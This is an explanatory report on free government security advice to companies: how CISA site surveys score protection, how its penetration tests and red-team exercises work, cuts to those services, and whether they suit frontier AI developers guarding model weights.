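# Government security advisers and free vulnerability assessments for private companies, and whether they suit frontier AI developers

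## What free government security advice is and who gives it

Many governments offer companies free or subsidised help with security, ranging from published guides to teams of specialists who try to break into a company's network. A company may refuse the help, or accept it and ignore the advice.

In the United States, the help often starts when a protective security adviser visits a privately owned site such as a refinery or a water treatment plant. These advisers work for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and advise companies on security but cannot order changes. On a first visit, the adviser tells the owner why the site matters and which services the government can provide, according to CISA's *Assist Visits*. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO),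 which examines federal programmes for Congress, described the next steps. If the owner agreed to a security survey, the adviser spent half a day to a full day on a structured questionnaire. A federal laboratory turned the answers into scores from 0 (low protection) to 100 (high protection), which the owner could compare with those of similar sites. An owner who wanted more could request a vulnerability assessment, a deeper examination of up to three days that identified specific weaknesses and suggested remedies. One of these assessments ended with optional suggestions to consider more cameras, put up barriers against fast-moving vehicles and train the guards better.

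In 2012, only the assessment produced suggestions. In the later version of the survey that DHS describes in *Infrastructure Survey Tool*, the owner also gets a written report with recommendations.

### What protective security covers

Protective security means the physical, personnel and cyber measures that protect an organisation's people, sites and information from deliberate harm. UK Government Security's *Introducing Government Security* gives each part its own definition. Physical security protects people, buildings and equipment. Cyber security protects information systems, and the data on them, from unauthorised access or misuse. Personnel security deals with the risk that trusted people exploit their legitimate access. (The British government adds a fourth part, technical security, for its own departments.)

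The three parts depend on each other, since a locked server room does little against an engineer whose pass opens the door, and vetting that engineer does not fix an unpatched server. The British method, which the police website ProtectUK summarises, therefore treats protective measures as effective only when planners design all three parts to complement one another. However, the advising agencies mostly specialise in one or two parts, so a company that wants complete advice usually has to deal with more than one agency.

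### The agencies and what they offer

Seven bodies in three countries matter most here.

- CISA coordinates the protection of US critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their loss would damage national security, the economy or public health. CISA has stationed protective security advisers in all 50 states and Puerto Rico.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage in the United States and warns companies that foreign spies are targeting.
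- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and shares some of what it learns about hackers with companies, chiefly defence contractors.
- Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises on physical and personnel security. NPSA is part of MI5, the domestic intelligence service.
- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on cyber security.
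- Germany's Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), the domestic intelligence service, briefs companies on espionage and sabotage.
- Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advises on cyber security and also supervises operators of critical infrastructure.

Terrorism shaped much of this work, but a growing share now deals with espionage. In 2023 Britain set up NPSA to replace a body whose remit was national infrastructure. The Home Office's *National Protective Security Authority* (2023) gives attempts to steal intellectual property from British institutions as one reason for the change, and lists businesses and universities among those the new body would help.

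The forms of help differ most in how much the company has to show the government.

| Form of help | Usual provider | Price to the company | What the company reveals | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site survey | CISA's protective security advisers | Free | Its guards, barriers, procedures and dependence on outside suppliers | Scores against similar sites and a written report |
| Network test | CISA | Free | Its working systems and whatever weaknesses the testers find | A list of weaknesses with remedies |
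| Published guidance | NPSA, NCSC, CISA, BSI | Free | Nothing, or answers to an online questionnaire | General advice, or an action plan built from the answers |
| Threat briefing | FBI, NSA, MI5, BfV, CISA | Free | Little | Information about who is targeting it and how, sometimes classified |
| Secondment (a temporary posting of an employee who stays on the original employer's books) | The agency that lends the expert | By agreement | The daily working of its security | An expert's time and contacts |

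Network tests vary in depth. The lightest is continual scanning of a company's internet-facing systems, which CISA (2022) listed in its catalogue of services. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, within an agreed scope, to find weaknesses. A red-team exercise is an authorised, covert imitation of a particular kind of attacker that also tests whether the defenders notice. *CISA Publishes Critical Infrastructure Red Team Findings* (Bennet, 2026) describes two such exercises at critical infrastructure organisations, one of which failed to detect and quarantine the threat.

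Some help is subsidised, not free. Britain, for instance, pays part of the cost of security reviews for up to 500 early-stage technology firms, under a scheme announced in NPSA's *Secure Innovation*. Even when advice is free, the company pays for the changes it recommends, such as a new fence. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that owners may have to absorb significant up-front costs to increase their security.

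Companies take a risk by revealing this information, since a good survey amounts to a list of a site's weak points. US law limits public disclosure of such material, but DHS may share it with authorised officials at every level of government who need to know it. In 2011, according to GAO, the department's inspector general warned that insufficient staff training and system vulnerabilities could put infrastructure data at risk, although the database that held the companies' submissions showed no high-risk flaws.

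The American part of the table also includes services that companies can no longer count on getting. According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, of September 2026, the number of active CISA staff working directly on the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 within a year. The agency cut most on-site assessments of chemical plants and limited its penetration testing. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA has also told field staff to stop performing six free cyber assessments in which an adviser took an operator through a questionnaire. CISA said these were redundant, and it now points operators to a shorter set of performance goals with its own questionnaire. Jeff Greene, who once ran the agency's cybersecurity division, disagreed because he thought the old assessments measured how secure an organisation was, while the goals help it decide where to look.

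### Why governments advise instead of ordering

Official explanations of why the assessments are voluntary usually start with ownership. The private sector owns the vast majority of US critical infrastructure, so CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Vulnerability Assessments* concludes that the assessments work only if owners choose to cooperate. Other federal bodies regulate security in particular sectors, such as nuclear power, but according to GAO, the DHS office that ran the surveys in 2012 had only limited authority to regulate most infrastructure directly. The office could offer a survey to a shopping centre or a dam, but in most cases could not require one.

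These two points explain why an agency such as CISA relies on persuasion, but not why a country does, because a legislature can change the law and private ownership has never exempted a company from regulation. For example, Congress let DHS regulate security at high-risk chemical plants, most of them privately owned, from 2007 until July 2023.

Another, probably stronger, reason for the government to offer help at all is that it holds information companies cannot get. Under the chemical rules, plants had to make sure that people with access to dangerous areas were not on the federal terrorist watchlist. Plants cannot consult that list, so the government ran the check for them. In its response to GAO, DHS said it had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 matches. The owners could not have found any of the 13 by spending more on security, and the service cost the government about $500,000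 a year. It ended when the rules lapsed. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, but DHS did not agree to it. The same reasoning applies to espionage, because an intelligence service may learn that foreign spies have chosen a company as a target long before the company sees any sign of it.

Owners may also be more candid with advisers who cannot punish them. Chemical companies and their associations told GAO that long relationships with particular CISA staff had let them discuss possible weaknesses openly, without fear of sanctions. DHS officials made a similar point in 2012, when they said they did not want to push surveys too hard in case this damaged their relationships with owners. This evidence comes from people with an interest in the answer, since few companies would ask for more inspections. It is still plausible that an owner would show an adviser a broken alarm that they would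 hide from an official who could punish them.

The most significant official judgment against relying on voluntary advice comes from Britain's Manchester Arena Inquiry (2021), led by the retired judge Sir John Saunders. In May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the arena, a concert venue that had access to free advice from a police counter-terrorism security adviser. The inquiry judged this system "inadequate to provide a proper level of protection to the public" (quoted by the Institute of Licensing), because the advice was voluntary and no law specifically required venues to identify and reduce the risk of terrorism. A company has its own reasons to guard its property, but weaker ones to pay for protection that mainly benefits other people.

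### Advisers, regulators, inspectors and consultants

A regulator sets binding rules and can penalise a company that breaks them. An inspector visits sites to check whether they comply, and the findings can lead to an order. An adviser may examine the same site and reach the same conclusions, but can only recommend changes. Mittal and Jones's presentation for small technology firms, *CISA Services for the DOE Small Business Innovation Research*, describes CISA as the nation's risk adviser, which helps its partners to make "informed, voluntary decisions and investments".

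The American chemical rules show that the effect of a security visit depends far more on legal power than on who makes it. While the rules were in force, about 3,200 high-risk plants had to write security plans that met 18 standards. Inspectors were to visit every two years, and CISA could order corrections. According to agency figures published by HSToday, CISA carried out about 160 inspections a month, and more than a third found security gaps, which were then added to the plant's plan for repair. When the legal authority expired, roughly 100 inspectors stayed at work and concentrated on a voluntary programme, according to a union official in Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. They had the same expertise as before, but CISA wrote during the lapse that it could not inspect high-risk sites, or help them plan, unless the sites came forward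 themselves.

It is less clear whether the plants became less secure as a result. Officials told GAO in June 2026 that CISA had not assessed the effects on the sector's security. The inspection figures show how many gaps officials found in mandatory inspections, but not how many of those gaps owners would have found and closed on their own.

Like a government adviser, a paid consultant has no power over the company, but the consultant works for the client, who chooses what is examined, pays the bill and owns the result. A government adviser works for the state, which also uses what it learns for its own purposes. DHS, for example, uses survey data to plan for special events and manage incidents. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was unclear who could replace CISA's free assessments at a price their users could afford. The cost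 of consultants is a serious problem for a small water utility but a minor one for a company with billions of dollars to spend. Such a company can hire almost any private expert, but it cannot buy the state's own intelligence.

### Model weights

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are of that second kind. Their most valuable asset is the model weights, a very large collection of numerical values that are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Training takes expensive computers and a great deal of expertise, but the resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model on suitable computers.

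A state might want that copy to save the cost of training or to narrow a technological gap with a rival. It could also run the model beyond the developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove the limits that stop it from helping with, say, a cyberattack. The developer would still have its own copy, so it might not notice the theft for some time, or ever, and it could not recall the stolen copy.

All three parts of protective security matter here, because a foreign service could enter through the network, recruit an employee or gain access to a data centre. RAND, an American research institute, has proposed a five-step scale of protection for model weights that runs from amateur attackers to the most capable states. Advice that is enough to stop amateurs may be useless against those states. The Manchester problem also applies. A developer has a good commercial reason to protect its model from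 a rival state, but much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

Existing services were developed for organisations other than frontier AI developers. American site surveys concentrate on infrastructure at risk from attacks or storms, and Britain's subsidised reviews are for young technology firms. This leaves open how much such services achieve when nobody has to accept them or act on them, and whether they suit a frontier AI developer, which can afford its own experts and may face the intelligence service of a major power.

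## How a US protective security adviser surveys a site

A company that accepts a site survey deals mostly with one person, the local protective security adviser. Surveys are one of five areas of work that CISA gives these advisers. They also run outreach and training, help secure events such as the Super Bowl, act as the link between officials and owners during a disaster, and support training on homemade bombs. They visit some sites with the FBI.

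GAO counted 88 adviser posts in July 2011. DHS had spread them across the country according to population and the concentration of important infrastructure. In that fiscal year DHS was due to send owners the results of 570 surveys, or six to seven per post. CISA's 2020 description of the programme gives no newer count of posts. The agency has since lost many staff, but it told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that its ten regions still have security advisers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that filling these field posts is one of CISA's hiring priorities. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026), published in September, lists discontinued assessments, and the site survey is not among them.

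### First contact

Under guidance that DHS issued in February 2011, advisers first approached the owners of "level 1" sites, whose loss could do damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, and then those of "level 2" sites, a much larger group. Other significant sites came next, including any that a higher-priority site depended on. A data centre might have qualified this way if a large hospital kept its records there. An owner can also ask CISA for a visit.

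The first meeting is the Assist Visit, where the adviser only introduces the government's services and scores nothing. A survey often follows, according to CISA. DHS's 2016 web page *Protective Security Advisors* still listed these meetings as "Enhanced Critical Infrastructure Protection visits".

### The questionnaire

To survey a site, the adviser meets with the people who run its security, operations, utilities and computer security. The visit takes between four hours and two days, depending on the site's size and complexity, according to *Protective Measures Index and Vulnerability Index* (2013). Argonne National Laboratory, the federal laboratory that designed the scoring, wrote the report for DHS.

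In 2012 the questionnaire, formally the Infrastructure Survey Tool, covered more than 1,500 variables. GAO described six components: physical security, security management, security force, information sharing, protective measures, and dependencies (reliance on outside supplies such as power and water). These contained 42 subcomponents, such as gates, lighting and access control.

Most of the questions behind the score are factual and have yes-or-no answers. The laboratory chose this form because one assessor might rate a fence four out of five and another might rate it two, but both can agree that it is chain link. Advisers also record the weakest example of each measure. If the data centre has a concrete wall on three sides and a chain-link fence on the fourth, they record chain link.

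The adviser then submits the answers online. Two rounds of analysts check them for inconsistencies, the adviser approves or clarifies the analysts' changes, and another group of specialists reviews the result before Argonne National Laboratory calculates the scores. These checks make the scores more consistent between advisers, but they cannot make up for an adviser who does not understand the site. Argonne lists the assessor's knowledge of a facility's technical functions as a limitation, since the same tool has to serve dams, hotels and hospitals.

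The survey has changed since GAO described it. In January 2013 the laboratory cut the index to five components. Questions about dependencies now count toward a separate resilience index, which measures how well a site withstands and recovers from a disruption. A component on the site's security history also replaced the one on protective measures. The latest official description, which DHS published in June 2023, doesn't give the number of variables, but it still lists all six subjects from 2012 and includes the scores, the comparison with similar sites and the interactive display.

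### From answers to a score

The index is a weighted sum of component scores. Each score ranges from 0 to 100, and the weights add up to 1.

The weights come from expert opinion. Specialists, most of them advisers, ranked the components by how much each contributes to protection, gave the top one a value of 100 and valued the others in proportion. They then discussed their differences and could revise their numbers. Each component's weight is its value divided by the total. To check the results, the laboratory put the same questions to senior security managers from a professional society in Chicago, who broadly agreed with the advisers. This shows that practitioners share a view of what matters, but the weights are not based on records of which measures had stopped real intruders.

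The table shows a worked example for the imaginary data centre. The five components come from the 2013 index, but all the weights and scores are invented.

| Component | Invented weight | Score, old fence | Points | Score, new fence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | 0.30 | 50 | 15.0 | 56 | 16.8 |
| Security management | 0.30 | 70 | 21.0 | 70 | 21.0 |
| Security force | 0.20 | 60 | 12.0 | 60 | 12.0 |
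| Information sharing | 0.10 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Security history | 0.10 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| **Index** | 1.00 | | **51.0** | | **52.8** |

The physical security score is a weighted sum of the scores for fences, gates, lighting and other elements. If fences have a weight of 0.15 and a better fence raises the fence score from 40 to 80, the physical security score rises by 40 × 0.15, or 6 points. The index then rises by 6 × 0.30, or 1.8 points.

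The effect can be even smaller with the weights in Argonne National Laboratory's example of a site that scores 50.81. A chain-link fence scores 50 out of 100 for its material, and a concrete one scores 100. Material counts for 0.313 of the fence score, fences for 0.116 of physical security, and physical security for 0.271 of the index, so replacing the chain link with concrete would add about half a point. The same site scores zero for security history because it has had no earlier vulnerability assessment and has no procedure for adding protection when the threat rises. Full marks on that component would add 7.9 points.

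This makes some sense, because an unwatched wall keeps few people out and no single measure should dominate a score for an entire site. But an owner who wanted a higher score could get it for less money with paperwork than with physical barriers.

### The dashboard

The owner receives the results in an interactive dashboard. Bars show the overall score and the score for each component, and three dots beside the bars mark the lowest, average and highest scores among similar sites that have been surveyed. The owner can change an answer, for example by choosing a taller fence, and see how the scores change. Six of the ten owners and operators GAO interviewed had used survey or assessment results to support proposals for security changes. A chart that places the site below its competitors is easy to show a finance director.

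The dashboard compares the data centre with other sites that volunteered, and companies that volunteer may differ from those that do not (a selection effect). If careful companies volunteer more often, the data centre could score below the dashboard average and still be better protected than most data centres in the country. Argonne National Laboratory adds that a low score can be reasonable for a site with little crime nearby, no history of threats and little to lose from an attack.

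### What the score does not measure

The index shows which measures a site has but not how long they would hold off a particular attacker, and physical protection often depends on that.

Suppose an alarm sounds as soon as an intruder touches the data centre's fence. Cutting through the old fence takes 20 seconds, and getting past the new one takes two minutes. If the guards need five minutes to arrive, the intruder gets through either fence before they do. If they need one minute, only the new fence gives them time to stop the intruder. The new fence raises the index by the same 1.8 points whether the guards take five minutes or one, because the calculation adds up points for fences and guards without comparing the fence's delay with the guards' response time.

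Adding scores together also lets strengths offset unrelated weaknesses. With the invented weights, the data centre could gain the same 1.8 points by raising its information-sharing score from 20 to 38, perhaps by signing agreements with neighbouring companies. Those agreements may be useful, but they would not delay an intruder at the fence. The laboratory partly guards against this problem by setting the fence score to zero if neither the site nor its most important areas are fully enclosed, however good the fence is elsewhere.

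Argonne National Laboratory defines a vulnerability index as 100 minus the protective measures index, but warns that this number does not correspond precisely to the probability that an attack would succeed. Adding a measure may not make a site less vulnerable if the measure doesn't suit the site or doesn't work properly with the rest of its security.

The weights can also vary considerably with the type of threat. Experts always set weights for a general threat and for two kinds of bomb, one of them in a vehicle, and sector representatives could add other threats. For a vehicle bomb at a commercial building, parking counts for 0.163 of physical security and fences for 0.044, whereas at a chemical plant fences count for 0.116. An operator worried about theft from a data centre would need separate weights. Even then the index would be incomplete, because none of the 11 questionnaire sections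 that feed it covers computer network defences. The sections do partly cover the insider threat, with questions about background checks and the handling of sensitive information.

### Longer and shorter alternatives

In 2012 the longer vulnerability assessment was officially called a Site Assistance Visit. Two National Guard members, a physical security planner and a systems analyst, usually carried it out with the adviser and could call in other specialists. They checked, for example, whether an attacker could reach the air-handling system and how well the building would withstand an explosion. Before 2010 these assessments had no consistent method, so nobody could compare results between sites. DHS then rebuilt them around roughly three-quarters of the survey's questions.

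The two services seem to have become more similar since then, as the survey now also comes with suggested remedies. CISA did not include Site Assistance Visits in its 2020 list of advisers' surveys and assessments. An owner may therefore now get suggested remedies from a visit of about a day, though probably without the specialist team.

Advisers use a much shorter tool, the Security Assessment at First Entry (SAFE), for small sites such as a shop or a house of worship. It helps them identify the most obvious weaknesses and suggest remedies. It suits an owner who has never had security advice, but it would probably be too basic for a data centre that already employs guards and a security manager.

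### Who can see the answers

The owner can ask DHS to treat the survey answers as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, a status that DHS created under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. Once a DHS office confirms that the material qualifies, the law restricts its release under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. A journalist or a competitor should therefore not be able to obtain the survey through such a request. DHS describes survey answers as "eligible" for this protection, so an owner should settle whether they will be protected before handing them over.

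The restriction on public release does little to protect the information from a foreign intelligence service, which would try to steal it rather than file a records request. That protection depends on how many officials have access and how well DHS secures its systems. Along with the 2011 warning about training and system vulnerabilities, the department's inspector general recommended that DHS track who could see the protected information and periodically review whether they still needed access. DHS began tracking whether those people had completed their training, but according to GAO, the inspector general's account of the response did not address whether DHS would review their continuing need for access.

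### Late results and follow-up

DHS guidelines gave advisers 30 days to deliver a dashboard. Managers also expected owners to have the vulnerability assessment report within 60 days, an unwritten target. GAO found from fiscal year 2011 records that DHS missed both targets most of the time.

| Product | Total | On time | Late | Delivery date missing or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey dashboard (30 days) | 570 | 139 | 344 | 87 |
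| Vulnerability assessment report (60 days) | 206 | 26 | 172 | 8 |

Of the 172 late assessment reports, 105 were more than 60 days overdue, so those owners waited at least four months. Even if every dashboard with a missing date had arrived on time, 60 percent of the dashboards would still have been late. One operator had heard nothing ten months after a survey and did not know that a dashboard was supposed to follow.

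Officials blamed the delays partly on a backlog after changes to the quality checks and on the need for the adviser and the owner to meet in person. They also said some advisers might be recording deliveries late or not at all. Owners now open the dashboard through a secure website, so they no longer need a meeting, but the checks still take time. A delay of several months can make a survey much less useful, because the site's managers may have set their budget or changed the site before they learn what the adviser found.

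The last step is a follow-up. From January 2011, advisers were supposed to ask owners 180 days after a survey what they had changed because of it. For vulnerability assessments, they were supposed to ask 365 days after delivering the report. Of the 522 owners due a 180-day follow-up by September 2011, 208 had one, which makes any figure for how much of the advice owners carried out less reliable.

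### What advisers and sector agencies thought

In a GAO poll at the end of 2011, 71 of 80 advisers rated the survey moderately to very useful for reducing risk, and 66 said the same of the vulnerability assessment. They were judging their own work, so their complaints may be more informative than their praise. Eleven said that late reports made the assessments less useful, and one wrote that the delays had created "a big credibility problem" with owners.

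DHS also averaged the survey scores across each sector, such as energy or water, and sent summaries to the federal agencies responsible for those sectors. Officials at all four agencies that GAO interviewed thought the surveys helped individual owners, but none found the summaries useful for understanding their sector. Three objected that the averages gave every site the same weight regardless of its size or importance. The fourth thought DHS had surveyed too few sites.

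Averaging can hide poor protection at the site that matters most. If nine small fuel depots scored 80 and the refinery that supplies them scored 30, for example, the average would be 75. Argonne National Laboratory similarly warns that scores from separate facilities cannot directly establish how well a whole sector is protected. DHS left the averaged scores out of its 2010 annual report after the agencies complained. In a wider DHS poll of sector officials in 2010, 42 of 79 answered "don't know" when asked how effective the survey programme was, and 23 rated it good or excellent at reducing risk.

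## How government teams test a company's network

The site survey's score leaves out network defences. CISA examines networks through separate services, which range from asking questions to breaking in covertly.

Suppose an engineer left the imaginary data centre a year ago and nobody closed their account. If an adviser working through a questionnaire asked about old accounts, the security manager might answer in good faith that the company deletes them. A scan from the internet would probably miss the account too, because it looks for exposed systems and does not try to log in. Penetration testers might guess the password and use the account to reach other systems. A red team could do the same, and would also learn whether anyone noticed that a former employee's account was in use.

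The more thorough services require more from the company and involve longer waits. The figures below come from CISA's *Cybersecurity Assessments Summary*, an undated table from one of the agency's regional offices. The table does not cover red-team exercises, and it still lists questionnaires that CISA withdrew in August 2026.

| Service | What the company provides | Length | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
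| Cyber Resilience Review (a questionnaire) | Time from its security manager, continuity planner and incident responders | 5 to 6 hours | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Vulnerability scanning | A signed letter and the internet addresses to scan | Continuous | 2 to 3 days |
| Remote penetration test | Agreed rules for the testers, and details of the systems in scope or access to them | Up to 6 weeks | 3 to 6 months |
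| Risk and Vulnerability Assessment | The same | 2 weeks of testing | 9 to 15 months |

### Guided questionnaires

In a Cyber Resilience Review, an adviser took the company's staff through 10 areas of security as they applied to one critical service, such as a utility's water supply. Shorter questionnaires covered narrower subjects. One dealt with suppliers, so someone who managed the company's contracts also took part. Another recorded which security controls the company had and produced an interactive dashboard similar to the one for the site survey.

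Advisers entered the answers into the Cyber Security Evaluation Tool, free desktop software that produces a report with recommended improvements. A company can also use the tool without an adviser.

With this method, nobody checks the answers against the company's systems, so the assessment misses the engineer's account if the manager answering does not know about it. But the questionnaires also covered things that a break-in attempt would not reveal, such as whether the company could keep its main service running during a crisis.

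### Continuous scanning

For vulnerability scanning, the company gives CISA a list of its internet addresses. CISA's computers repeatedly check those addresses for services that outsiders can reach and for known flaws. According to an archived CISA page, *Reducing the Risk of a Successful Cyber Attack*, the company gets a weekly report and extra alerts between reports when needed.

Scanning needs little work from either side, so CISA can offer it widely. CISA (2025) used data from 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations that enrolled between August 2022 and August 2024.

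The scan covers only fixed public addresses, and CISA will not scan a server that the company forgets to list. A clean report also doesn't rule out weak passwords inside the company's network or employees who might open a malicious link.

### The Risk and Vulnerability Assessment

The Risk and Vulnerability Assessment combines a penetration test with a review of how the company has configured its operating systems and databases. According to CISA's fact sheet *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment* (2022), the company asks for a test, hears a briefing and signs the paperwork. It then agrees with CISA on dates, contacts and the systems the testers may attack.

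Testers spend one week attacking from outside, to see how an outsider might get in, and one week working from inside, to see how far an intruder could go afterwards. The work can include testing the company's websites and wireless networks and sending fake emails to try to trick its staff. The testers brief the company on their first findings and deliver the full report within 10 days of finishing. CISA later asks what the company has fixed. *Risk and Vulnerability Assessment*, an older description from NCATS, the CISA unit that ran the tests, set this follow-up at 180 days.

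The report describes the flaws the testers found, how to fix them, and the route the testers took. The route can be more useful than a list of flaws, because several minor problems may add up to a serious one. A weak password on an unimportant computer matters more if that computer also stores an administrator's login details.

CISA (2024) reported 143 assessments in its analysis for fiscal year 2023, the newest yearly analysis it had listed as of July 2025. The Coast Guard, which tests ports and other maritime organisations, did some of them. Not all 143 were at companies, since CISA also tests federal agencies and state and local governments.

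The testers mostly got in by ordinary means. In 41 percent of successful attempts to gain entry, they used real logins that they had guessed, stolen or found still set to a default password. Deceptive emails were the second most common method. In 89 percent of the Coast Guard's assessments, testers recovered passwords from the scrambled form in which computers store them, and used these to reach the accounts that control a whole network. Many organisations in different sectors had the same weaknesses. The testers succeeded with methods that CISA had already described in earlier years' analyses, so publishing the lessons had evidently not been enough to protect these organisations.

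The 41 percent is a share of successful attempts, not of organisations with badly protected accounts. CISA's *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* warns that the sample is too small to represent the country statistically. Organisations that ask for a test may also differ from the rest, though it is hard to know in which direction.

The method has limits that more tests would not remove. Testers look for the easiest way in, so they may never try a harder route that a patient attacker would use. They also avoid disrupting the company's work, so they do not find out how well the company would recover from real damage.

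CISA compared its testers' methods with those of hackers linked to the Chinese state. One such group, Volt Typhoon, rarely installs malicious software once inside a network. Like the testers, it relies on tools that are already there. Fixing common weaknesses should therefore hinder some state hackers as well as criminals. Those fixes would have done much less against Storm-0558, a group that used a signing key it had obtained and an error in Microsoft's code to break into US government email accounts. A test of the government's own network would probably not have found that error.

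### What a red team adds

A red-team exercise also tests the people who are supposed to notice an intruder. The company must let the team into its working systems as a hidden attacker, without warning most of its defenders. CISA explains in an advisory that the team measures how long an intruder could remain on the network, so an exercise has to last long enough for the defenders to have a fair chance of detecting the team. Afterwards, the team reviews what went well and badly with the defenders and system administrators.

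In August 2026 CISA published a report on two exercises it had run at the same time, using nearly identical methods, for organisations that had asked for them. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from the water industry's security information-sharing body, identifies one organisation as a water and wastewater utility and the other as part of the government services sector.

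At the government services organisation, the team broke into several workstations, gained wider privileges and moved on to other systems. Bennet reports that the organisation's security operations centre, which watches for intrusions, never flagged any of this. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* adds that the organisation did receive alerts but largely let the attack continue. The failure was most likely in the people or procedures rather than the software. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the organisation learned of the break-in only when CISA told it.

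The water utility's staff isolated the affected computers within minutes. CISA then resumed the test on the assumption that an attacker had got in anyway. The team took full control of the system that manages accounts and permissions, and it reached sensitive business systems and cloud services, as it had at the other organisation. If CISA had stopped when the defenders caught the first intrusion, the utility might never have learned how weak its internal barriers were.

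These two results show why a company might want a red team even if it already has a list of its technical flaws, since the same flaws are much more dangerous when nobody responds to an alarm. Two organisations are too few to show how common either result is.

A red team can also show how far an attacker could spread from a company's office network. In an earlier exercise, an unnamed infrastructure organisation asked CISA to test how well it detected and responded to attacks, and *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, 2024) reports that the team reached a dashboard for industrial equipment. However, a red team tries only some of the possible routes, so defenders who catch it may still miss an attacker who comes in another way.

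### Capacity and staff losses

CISA has only been able to test a small number of organisations each year. Security Magazine's *CISA releases FY2019 Risk Vulnerability Assessment Infographic* (2020) describes an analysis of 44 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments from fiscal year 2019. CISA (2022) analysed 112 from fiscal year 2021, and CISA (2023) analysed 121 from fiscal year 2022. The count for fiscal year 2023 was 143, but it includes the Coast Guard's tests, so some of the increase may not be CISA's own.

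If each of those 143 assessments took the standard two weeks of testing, they took 286 weeks in total. That would keep about six teams busy all year, not counting planning and report writing. With that workload, a wait of 9 to 15 months could easily build up.

The service is free, so a company cannot pay to shorten the wait. CISA says it orders the queue to prevent any one organisation or sector from taking too much of its capacity, and to collect data from a varied sample of the country. This is a reasonable way to share a public service, but a company with an urgent problem may have to wait behind one whose sector CISA has tested less often.

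Specialists in industrial equipment were scarce even before the recent cuts. In GAO's *Improvements Needed in Addressing Risks to Operational Technology* (2024), CISA officials said four employees and five contractors did threat hunting and incident response for the computers that run physical machinery. They did not think nine people could handle significant attacks in several places at once. This team did different work from the penetration testers, but its size gives an idea of how few specialists some of CISA's services depend on.

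CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the departures included regional outreach and infrastructure security staff, which made it harder to deliver services to operators. DHS has announced plans to hire 600 people, and CISA began making offers for 329 essential posts. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, a security firm, said it was unclear by late August 2026 how many had started work.

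The table of waiting times may be several years old, so it cannot show how the cuts affected them. Waits have probably grown if demand held steady, but they could have shrunk if companies stopped requesting assessments.

### The end of six questionnaires

On August 25, 2026, James Harrell, acting head of the division that employs CISA's field staff, told them to stop performing six assessments, according to a person who described the meeting to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA confirmed the decision. The six were the Cyber Resilience Review, a survey called Cyber Resilience Essentials, the supplier assessment, the security controls survey, and two assessments of how well an organisation could handle ransomware and other intrusions.

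Chris Butera, the acting head of CISA's Cybersecurity Division, said the agency was retiring "some legacy questionnaire assessments" to reduce redundancy. CISA now directs operators to its Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, voluntary practices it first published in 2022. Butera said the goals had the same objectives as the old assessments and would produce better data for national comparisons.

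Cybersecurity Dive reported another explanation, that CISA's leaders had concluded the assessments were not worth the cost. Butera's division maintained the software and analysed the results, and the person who described the meeting said the division no longer wanted to do this work. That person took the field staff's side in a dispute between two divisions, so the account may be biased.

The six questionnaires overlapped, especially those on ransomware, incidents and resilience, so they could plausibly be called redundant. An agency that has lost a third of its staff could also reasonably stop asking companies about their defences before it stops testing them. But neither point shows that the goals can replace all six questionnaires. CISA and the federal standards agency NIST describe the goals as a minimum for every organisation, so a company that already meets them may learn little from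 a questionnaire about them. The Cyber Resilience Review, by contrast, tried to measure how mature a company's security was.

Greene, the former head of the Cybersecurity Division, objected that the goals and the old assessments worked together, and did not see why one should replace the other. Daniel, the former White House coordinator, also objected, expecting the country's overall cyber risk to rise. Tatyana Bolton, who runs an industry group for the security of industrial systems, said severe budget cuts had forced CISA to reduce its direct support. Healey (2026), in *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments*, argues that the government should replace the assessments with something better.

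Without published results, there is little evidence for either the agency's low opinion of the assessments or the critics' high one. Calderone pointed out that no public data show how many operators used them or what difference they made. He doubted that CISA's regional staff could ever have reached all 50,000 of the country's small water utilities. GAO had recommended in 2024 that CISA measure customer satisfaction with its services for industrial systems, which included the evaluation tool behind the questionnaires, and DHS agreed.

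### What remains, and who can withdraw it

CISA retired six services, but vulnerability scanning, the Risk and Vulnerability Assessment and red-team exercises were not among them. The agency published its two red-team results in the same week it ended the questionnaires. The Risk and Vulnerability Assessment therefore appears to still be offered, but probably with less capacity, since GAO found in September 2026 that CISA had limited its penetration testing for the chemical sector.

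The evaluation tool is also still available, but its latest version no longer includes the six assessments. Anyone can download an older version and complete the assessments without an adviser. The questions in those versions will gradually go out of date, and CISA's staff will no longer help companies interpret the results.

The questionnaires stopped without any change in the law, unlike the mandatory inspections of chemical plants, which stopped because Congress let a law expire. GAO lists answering infrastructure owners' requests for technical help among CISA's main responsibilities, but this duty is general, so CISA has a lot of freedom to choose what help it gives. Before the August decision, CISA had already retired three products and services for industrial systems, which GAO's 2024 report describes in an appendix.

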